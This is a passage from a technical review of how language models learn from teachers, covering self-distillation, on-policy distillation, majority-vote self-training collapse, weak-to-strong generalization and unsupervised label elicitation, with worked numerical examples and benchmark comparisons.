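Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, though many others have a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens lead to different workable solutions. Suppose sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover at least 90 per cent of the probability:

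| Position | Original probabilities | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.92, and eight others at 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fork | 0.45, 0.30, 0.17, and eight others at 0.01 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |

The same rule leaves only one option at the lock but several at the fork. A temperature above 1 then makes the fork's remaining options more equally likely. Lowering the original model's temperature would make errors at locks less likely but reduce variety at forks, and raising it would do the reverse. When the team varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent, far below the 55.3 per cent after training.

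The quality of the training solutions seems to matter little. In one test, the team sampled them at temperature 2 without excluding any tokens. About 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Fine-tuning on them still raised pass@1 from 42.4 to 48.1 per cent, provided that the trained model excluded unlikely tokens when it generated its final answers.

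The lock-and-fork explanation doesn't fully account for that test. A student that fitted this data perfectly would have token probabilities proportional to the square roots of the original model's, so sampling from it at any temperature would be the same as sampling from the original model at twice that temperature. The gain must therefore come either from an imperfect fit or from temperatures that the team did not try on the original model.

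Chenebaux used a version of this method with an answer key, fine-tuning Nautile-370M on verified answers. That stage alone added 2.1 points on grade-school mathematics. The gain is smaller than Zhang and colleagues', but the model, task and sampling all differ from theirs, so the comparison doesn't show that checking the answers is unhelpful.

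## Teachers that give signed signals: on-policy distillation

Power distillation gives every sampled answer a positive weight, but other ways of learning from a teacher lower the probability of some of the student's text. The most common is on-policy distillation. The student (the model being trained) writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers it for the others.

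*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes, whereas on-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token of its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have reported using this method or a close variant.

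### Where the minus signs come from

Write q for the teacher and π for the student. The reverse KL divergence is an average over the student's own answers:

reverse KL = E[ log π(y) − log q(y) ]

The parameters affect both the sampling and the term log π(y) inside the average. The inside term contributes E[∇log π(y)], which is zero by the baseline proof. To reduce the divergence, training therefore moves the parameters in the direction

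E[ (log q(y) − log π(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

This is REINFORCE with the log-ratio as the return. An answer has a negative weight whenever the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does.

These weights can equal ordinary advantages. If the teacher is the reward-tilted version of the current student, q(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z, then the log-ratio log(q(y)/π(y)) is R(y)/β − log Z, which is a scaled return minus a baseline. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a solve rate of 0.25 and β = 1, correct answers have weight +0.64 and wrong ones −0.36.

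Strictly, each token's weight should be the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, because the choice of a token affects what follows. Most implementations use only the token's own:

A_t = log q(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t is the text before the token. This shortcut introduces a bias, since a token gets no blame for leading the student somewhere bad, but it makes the gradient much less noisy. For a student and teacher that disagree slightly at one position, it gives these weights:

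| Token | Student | Teacher | Weight if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 |

The weight averages −0.04 over the student's samples. This average always equals minus the reverse KL at that position, so it is never positive. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distill Where You Fail* that most token weights are negative in practice and argue that this suppresses learning. On fresh samples, however, a shared negative amount works like a baseline, adding noise without changing the average update. It can do more harm when the answers are stale.

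### One token or the whole vocabulary

If the teacher's full distribution is available, training can compare it with the student's at every position. With reverse KL, this changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.085, +0.012 and +0.073. Scoring only the sampled token gives the same changes on average, but with much more noise. The student samples C one time in ten, and when it does, C's logit rises by 0.62.

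With forward KL, the logits change by −0.10, 0 and +0.10, as in the earlier example with the same probabilities. The weights on the log-probabilities are the teacher's probabilities, so they are positive and sum to one. So the same teacher scoring the same text can give positive or signed weights, depending on the divergence.

Forward and reverse KL, computed over the full vocabulary, are never negative. Under forward KL, the gradient on each logit is at most 1 in size. Reverse KL has no such limit, because the log-ratio grows without bound as the teacher's probability for a token the student might produce approaches zero.

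The loss in the sampled version is bounded below only if the program keeps recalculating the weights. Suppose the student gives a token probability π = 0.30 and the teacher gives it q = 0.03. The weight, log q − log π, starts at −2.3, shrinks to −0.69 when the student's probability reaches 0.06, and becomes positive if that probability falls below 0.03. Each step reduces ½(log q − log π)², which cannot go below zero. A wrong-answer penalty of −1 does not shrink or change sign as the token's probability falls. If the program computes a negative weight once and reuses it for many steps, the loss has no minimum, as in naive REINFORCE.

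*Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) provides the cleanest test of how much sampling hurts performance. Chen and Pang distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with reverse KL. The full-vocabulary version averaged 27.45 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks and the sampled version averaged 24.80 per cent, although both have the same average update at each position.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. A 1.7-billion-parameter student learned to write a car's planned path as text. Its average error was 0.373 metres when it trained on full distributions, close to the teacher's 0.355, and 0.579 metres when it trained on sampled log-ratios. With sampled log-ratios, the student also got worse after the first pass through the data. The comparison is not fully controlled, because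 the full-distribution student used a different divergence and half of its training sequences were correct paths from the dataset.

### Teachers on unfamiliar text

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that it might never have written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested how this affects a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student began answers to AIME problems, and the teacher took over after different numbers of tokens. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from mistakes that the teacher could no longer undo, but such mistakes also limit how useful its feedback can be.

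Training showed a matching pattern. Raising the maximum answer length from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the student, but progress levelled off around 16,000 and accuracy fell at 39,000.

When the teacher has no clear preference, log q is nearly the same for every token, so the differences between weights come from the student alone and don't indicate which token is better. The formula implies that these weights push the student towards equal probabilities, and so towards more random text. For example, if the teacher gives A, B and C a third each, their weights are −0.59, +0.11 and +1.20. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue instead that the weights reinforce the student's existing habits.

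The paper's remedy adds a reward at positions where the student is uncertain, favoring candidate tokens that leave the teacher confident about the token after them. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain was 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The reward keeps the student in contexts where the teacher is confident, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, because a confident teacher can still be wrong.

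### A teacher that has seen the solution

The teacher can also be the student itself with extra information, an idea already present in STaR's hints. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, applies it to answers that the model has already written:

1. The model answers a question several times, and a checker or test program evaluates the answers.
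2. For each answer, the program builds a second prompt containing the question and some feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from the same group.
3. The model, given this prompt, computes new probabilities for each position of its original answer.
4. Training moves the model without the feedback towards these new probabilities.

In the basic version, a possible next token v has the weight

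log π(v | x, f, y_<t) − log π(v | x, y_<t)

where f is the feedback. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback said to leave out n. The weights were strongly negative at the few tokens that caused the mistake and close to zero elsewhere. GRPO would have penalised every token equally.

At about the same time, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which shows the teacher a worked solution from the dataset. OPSD's main version uses forward KL over the whole vocabulary, so its weights are positive. On AIME 2025, forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent after 50 steps, compared with 37.5 per cent for reverse KL.

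Both methods use information about correctness. OPSD needs reference solutions, while SDPO needs either a checker that identifies a successful answer or a program that reports what went wrong. In this respect they are closer to GRPO than to distillation from a larger model, which needs no such information.

In published results with Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 48.8 per cent on recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated answers. SDPO can also learn before the model first solves a problem, when GRPO has no gradient. On nine very hard programming problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the untrained model.

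OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three mathematics competitions from 37.1 to 43.4 per cent, while GRPO reached only 37.7. On Qwen3-8B, OPSD reached 64.8 per cent and GRPO 64.0. These are the best scores during training, and OPSD's score on the larger model had fallen to 63.4 by step 100. Its main advantage on that model was that it needed less computation, since it generated one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

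Both methods need a stable teacher. When SDPO's teacher always had the student's latest parameters, training eventually diverged, and the student's best accuracy was 36.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher and 49.3 per cent with a slowly updated one. Zhao and colleagues freeze the teacher. They also cap how much each vocabulary entry can add to the measured divergence between teacher and student, because differences in style would otherwise outweigh differences in mathematics.

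### What the student actually learns

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, reproduced both methods in October 2026 and found much weaker evidence of better reasoning. SDPO's original programming test had used the same problems for training and evaluation, with half of each problem's test cases held back. The new study divided the problems themselves into two sets and ran each method four times for 200 steps. The table shows the change in accuracy on unseen problems, in percentage points:

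| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

Models trained with SDPO did improve on the training problems, even on test cases they had not seen, where Qwen3-8B gained 18.4 points. So they had learned the problems, not just the tests. They also wrote fewer structurally different solutions to those problems than models trained with GRPO. With both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on the training problems after about 160 steps, twice as long as the original comparison ran.

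The results on science questions were similar. Averaged over five domains, SDPO and GRPO scored about the same on the domain they were trained on, at 66.1 and 67.0 per cent. But training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. Hübotter and colleagues had found better retention after training on programming, with SDPO's average on general benchmarks falling only from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 for GRPO. The two studies used different training tasks and benchmarks, so how much SDPO harms performance in other domains probably depends on both.

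For OPSD, Adhinarta and colleagues varied what the teacher saw. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a "thinking" mode or answer more directly, and OPSD had used a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student. These are Qwen3-8B's averages on the three competitions, in per cent:

| Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested with thinking | Student tested without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 63.1 | 19.3 |
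| The right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| One for a different problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |

Giving the teacher the right solution worked no better than giving it a wrong one or none. With a non-thinking teacher, scores without thinking stayed between 19.1 and 20.4 per cent, so the large gains came from copying the thinking mode. The students often wrote the marker that closes a thinking block even though none was open. Without the solution, OPSD needs no correctness labels, but it then teaches the model's direct mode to do something its thinking mode can already do.

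The same study compared gradients. A perfect reward-tilted teacher would give updates in the same direction as the policy gradient. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The reference was GRPO's gradient on unseen problems:

| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.118 | −0.172 to −0.157 (OPSD) |
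| Programming | +0.121 | −0.167 (SDPO) |

The self-distillation gradients were far less noisy than GRPO's, but low noise does not help if the direction is wrong. The measurement applies only to the first small step, so a negative similarity doesn't rule out a gain over a longer run. OPSD with a thinking teacher also had negative similarity, yet it raised the student's accuracy without thinking from 19.3 per cent to between 33.1 and 44.6 per cent.

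### Confidence the student has not earned

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had already proposed in March that such failures occur because a model shown the solution has no need to explore or express doubt. On 100 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 13,054 tokens per answer without the solution, including 182.5 words such as "wait" or "maybe". With the full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

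They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on ordinary answers lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2 per cent. All the answers were correct and all the weights were positive, so the larger drop came from the content of the targets. The model had learned to write as if it could see a solution, but it would not have one in the test.

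SDPO caused the same problem on mathematics, lowering AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40 per cent while GRPO raised it slightly. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues suggest that a short, confident style works when the questions are similar, as in the chemistry tests where SDPO did well. Hübotter and colleagues had presented SDPO's shorter answers as a benefit, because GRPO's long ones often returned to the same points. Both views can be right, because only some hesitation helps to catch errors.

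Yang and colleagues identify another difficulty with giving the teacher information the student lacks. Suppose two valid solutions to a problem begin differently. The teacher gives opening A a probability of 0.9 when it is shown one solution and 0.1 when it is shown the other. The student is not shown either solution, so its best choice is 0.5, which leaves a forward KL of 0.37 that no legitimate learning can remove. If each training problem always comes with the same solution, the student can still reduce the loss by memorising which solution goes with which problem.

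In one set of experiments with on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The student increasingly mentioned a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt.

### Letting a checker overrule the teacher

Several newer methods keep the checker's result and use the teacher only to distribute credit among the tokens. In Yang and colleagues' RLSD, the checker's result determines the sign of each token's weight, and the teacher's log-ratio affects only the weight's size. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, RLSD raised average accuracy by 4.69 points over the untrained model, and 200 steps of RLSD gave better results than 400 steps of GRPO.

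Residual Advantage, from Chen and Pang, replaces the log-ratio with the difference in probabilities, d = q − p, where p is the student's probability. The teacher's signal for a sampled token a is

S(a) = d(a) − Σ p(v) d(v)

For the student and teacher in the first table, this gives −0.05 for A, +0.05 for B and +0.15 for C. The signal always lies between −0.5 and 2. By contrast, a token with probability 0.3 under the student and one in a million under the teacher has a log-ratio of −12.6. The method then subtracts the answer's average signal and adds the result to the checker's advantage:

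token weight = answer's advantage + λ ( S − average S in the answer )

The average weight in an answer therefore still comes from the checker, but a doubtful step in a correct answer can have a negative weight. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, average accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks was, in per cent:

| Training signal | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only (REINFORCE++) | 25.67 | 33.86 |
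| Teacher only, full vocabulary | 27.45 | 34.61 |
| Both (Residual Advantage) | 29.25 | 37.12 |

Residual Advantage beat checker-only training in all 24 comparisons, but these are not independent, because they reuse the same training runs across benchmarks and measures. On the smaller student, log-ratios with the same centring reached at most 28.04 per cent, which suggests that the bounded signal helps. A stronger teacher signal, which added the teacher's most probable token wherever the student ranked another one higher, lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

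Han and colleagues instead use the teacher only on problems where every answer in a group is wrong, which leaves GRPO with no gradient. They also fine-tune on the teacher's correct solutions to those problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 55.4 per cent on mathematics and 67.1 per cent on programming, compared with 51.6 and 60.0 per cent for GRPO. They describe simply adding the two losses as ineffective, but their results support this only for mathematics. On programming, the sum beat GRPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points in all three model pairs.

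### Source of the signal against sign of the weights

The table classifies the main methods by where their signal comes from and whether any sampled answer or token can have a negative weight on its log-probability.

| Source of the signal | Correctness information? | Positive weights only | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Only if someone has checked them | Supervised fine-tuning, DFT | – |
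| Checker | Yes | Rejection sampling, ReST-EM, reward-weighted regression, REINFORCE with returns of 1 and 0 | GRPO, PPO, TOPR, NFT, RIFT, Target Policy Optimization |
| The model's own votes or confidence | No | REINFORCE on votes, without a baseline | TTRL, confidence rewards with GRPO |
| Frozen copy of the model | No | Power self-distillation, on-policy power distillation, Simple Self-Distillation | Reinforcement learning on the copy's log-probability |
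| Larger teacher | No | Fine-tuning on its answers, on-policy distillation with forward KL | On-policy distillation with reverse KL |
| Same model, shown a solution or feedback | Yes | OPSD with forward KL, STaR's hinted answers | SDPO, OPSD with sampled tokens |
| Same model in thinking mode, shown no solution | No | OPSD without the solution | – |
| Checker and teacher together | Yes | – | Residual Advantage, RLSD, Han and colleagues' method |

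## What happens when the teacher is wrong

Positive weights that sum to one move a model steadily towards its target, whether or not the target is right. At each token position, the average update is the teacher's probabilities minus the model's, which doesn't depend on whether the teacher is correct. If a teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the loss still falls to its minimum, and the trained model gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten. A smooth loss curve and a large effective sample size are signs of stable optimisation, but not evidence of better answers.

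For sharpening, there is an exact condition for when accuracy improves.

### When sharpening raises accuracy

Let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let A be the accuracy of answers drawn from the power distribution π_α. Increasing α slightly changes the probability of an answer at the rate

π_α(y) · ( log π₀(y) − average of log π₀ under π_α )

so answers that are more probable than average gain and the others lose. Multiplying by R(y) and summing over all answers gives the identity that Tomihari and Sato prove:

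dA/dα = Cov( R(y), log π₀(y) )

The covariance is over answers drawn from π_α. With right-or-wrong returns it equals

A(1 − A) · (L_correct − L_wrong)

where L_correct and L_wrong are the average values of log π₀ for the correct and the wrong answers drawn from π_α. More sharpening therefore raises accuracy exactly when the correct answers are, on average, more probable under the original model than the wrong ones.

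Because the averages depend on α, the condition can hold at first and fail later. Take two prompts, and treat each answer as a single response. Both have a correct answer with probability 0.40. On the prompt with scattered errors, three wrong answers have 0.20 each. On the prompt with a strong rival, one wrong answer has 0.45 and another 0.15. At α = 4, the accuracies are

scattered errors: 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 3 × 0.20⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0304 ≈ 0.84

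strong rival: 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 0.45⁴ + 0.15⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0671 ≈ 0.38

| α | Accuracy, scattered errors | Accuracy, strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

With a strong rival, a little sharpening still helps, because the wrong answer with probability 0.15 quickly becomes less likely. As it disappears, the rival makes up a growing share of the wrong answers and raises their average log-probability. At α ≈ 1.9, that average rises above the correct answer's log-probability, and accuracy starts to fall.

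Tomihari and Sato checked the identity on MATH-500 by replacing correctness with artificial rewards whose correlation with the model's log-probability varied. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between reward and log-probability.

They also bound how much of the teacher's gain reaches a student that fits it imperfectly. With right-or-wrong returns, the student's gain is at least the teacher's gain minus √(KL/2), where KL is the forward divergence from the teacher to the student. A divergence of 0.02 therefore reduces the gain by at most 0.10. On the prompt with scattered errors, a student with that divergence gains at least 0.34, compared with the teacher's 0.44. On the prompt with a strong rival, fitting the teacher perfectly at α = 4 would make the student slightly worse.

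### Frozen and updated teachers

A frozen teacher with α = 2 would leave accuracy on the strong-rival prompt at 0.42, however long training continued. If each round instead sharpened the previous round's model with α = 2, the effective exponent would double each round and accuracy would move down the table, from 0.42 after the first round to 0.38, 0.28 and 0.13 after the next three. A developer who measured only the first round would see an improvement. The same procedure would make the model almost perfect on the prompt with scattered errors, so updating the teacher amplifies both good and bad preferences.

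More samples make a majority vote more accurate only if the model's favourite answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers:

| Answers per vote | Wrong labels if the model is right 60% of the time | Wrong labels if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

When the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more votes makes the labels worse. It also makes them look more reliable, because the majority is just as clear as when that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes more cautious updates on questions with close votes. This method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 tests, but it addresses only cases where the majority differs from the model's most likely answer. On hard questions, the bigger problem is that the most likely answer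 is itself wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

The most direct comparison of frozen and updated labels is in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on about 17,400 competition problems, labelling each problem by a vote over 32 fresh answers every time it came up. Like other models trained on their own votes, it improved and then collapsed. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

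In another run, the model voted once on every problem before training, and training used those stored labels throughout. This run stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the run with updated labels did at its peak. Both runs used signed advantages, so the difference came from whether the labels could change. The stored labels were not necessarily good, since this model also improves with coin-toss rewards. Freezing them only prevented new errors from feeding back into training.

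Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the model's true solve rate or, without labels, by the size of its majority. Both selections delayed the collapse, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. Its final accuracy was about that of a model trained on the true answers to the full set. A large majority is more often right, so this selection leaves mostly problems that sharpening helps. But the model gets no training on the problems it finds hardest, and problems with a confident wrong majority stay in the training set.

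Some methods update the teacher slowly. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a model to judge pairs of answers, combines the model's current vote on each pair with the labels stored in earlier rounds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews other safeguards, including slowly updated teachers and a monitor that intervenes when correct answers seem to be vanishing from the vote. It concludes that these safeguards make a model less prone to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Slow updates give developers more time to notice a problem, but the problem remains if nobody checks for it.

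### Learning from a weaker teacher

A teacher may also be wrong because it is less capable than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They then measured the performance gap recovered:

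PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75, and the same student trained on true labels scores 90, the PGR is 0.5. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered much less of it when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

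The student can beat its teacher only by failing to fit the target. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student would copy every error, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. They saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than the teacher, as its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point required true labels.

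Their most effective remedy on these tasks was a second loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. This term is a form of sharpening, so it should help only where the student's own predictions are mostly right, and on some tasks it did lower accuracy.

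Later work confirms that the student's performance depends heavily on the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves error bounds which imply that the weak teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student should not train on its labels for too long. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher labelled images unlike those it had learned from, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

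The highest published PGR comes from methods that AI agents invented. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80 per cent chance of being the better one, the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is wrong on 30 per cent of such examples. The probability of A is then

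0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and the student trains on a target of 63 per cent A. When the team tried this method on a chat dataset with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The model's own preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels.

The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR score as often as they liked. True labels therefore guided the search for a method, even though the method doesn't use them. Developers facing a task that nobody can grade would have no such score, so they would have to borrow a method from another task, which doesn't always work. The agents' best method also did well on mathematics and code, but another method the team tested failed on code, where the strong model's untrained judgements were poorer.

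### Labels the model elicits from itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the weak teacher and have the pretrained model label the data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = c · Σ log P(label of example i | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

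The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, rules out solutions like giving every example the same label. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and occasionally accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck. The model is then fine-tuned on the finished labels, which stay fixed.

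The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels, in per cent:

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Self-elicited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

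The reference labels are true answers, except in the third row, where they come from individual crowd workers. People scored only about 60 per cent on the blog posts, so the self-elicited labels brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. The same team also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on self-elicited labels and the other using a reward model trained on human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

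The method finds whichever concept makes the labels most predictable, which may not be the one the developers intended. Wen, Ankner and colleagues show this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. This rule isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem, and accuracy was no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) addresses the same limit in theory, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

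A more worrying failure occurs when the data contain a wrong concept that is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test for this. They tested a less compute-intensive relative of the coherence method, along with several methods that look for a "truth" direction in the model's internal activations. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning when the task was to judge whether they were factually correct. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions.

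No method was reliable on these datasets, on others with very few wrong examples, or on others whose questions have no factual answer. Training on easier questions with known answers did not fix the problem, and combining this training with unsupervised methods only partly helped. The resulting labels can still be consistent and easy to predict, so the coherence score does not reveal the problem.

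### Checks that need few labels or none

The most useful check is a small sample with trustworthy answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of their training problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on three competition benchmarks peaked at almost the same step.

A sample of this size can reveal a collapse but may not reveal small losses. With one answer per problem and an accuracy near 40 per cent, the standard error is 3.7 points, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.38 would be indistinguishable from noise. Comparing several answers to the same problems before and after training reduces the noise. If a rare failure never appears in 174 results, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

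Developers can also use such a sample before they train. They can draw several answers to each audited problem from the power sampler, compare the log-probabilities of the right and wrong ones, and estimate the covariance directly. The sign of the covariance predicts whether more sharpening would help on similar problems. However, people can audit only the questions they can answer. Wrong majorities are most common on hard questions, so an audit of easier ones is likely to be too optimistic.

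*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) finds that replacing a few of the wrong voted labels with true ones also substantially reduces collapse, provided the right ones are chosen. However, every strategy it compared chose only among examples whose labels were already known to be wrong, and finding those examples is most of the difficulty in practice.

When a program can test an answer, the result can correct the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in the vote, which sometimes changes the winner. But code can pass every supplied test and still fail on other inputs, and a program that repeats a solution's arithmetic won't detect that the solution misread the question.

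Several warning signs can be measured without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy began to fall. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that the majority's share of the answers rises faster when a model trains on its own votes than when it trains on true answers. Because the share rises in both cases, we can't tell whether it is rising too fast without a run on true answers for comparison.

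Distance from the starting model is also a poor measure of harm. At α = 4, sharpening moves the distribution further from the original on the prompt with scattered errors (KL divergence 0.42), where accuracy doubles, than on the prompt with a strong rival (0.15), where accuracy falls.

Measures of diversity are more informative if they compare answers across different prompts. A model that gives the same final answer to unrelated problems has almost certainly collapsed, while one that always gives the same answer to a single problem may have learned it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on a single response to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Variety across prompts can also mislead, since Ding's small network kept its two answers balanced but was right only half the time.
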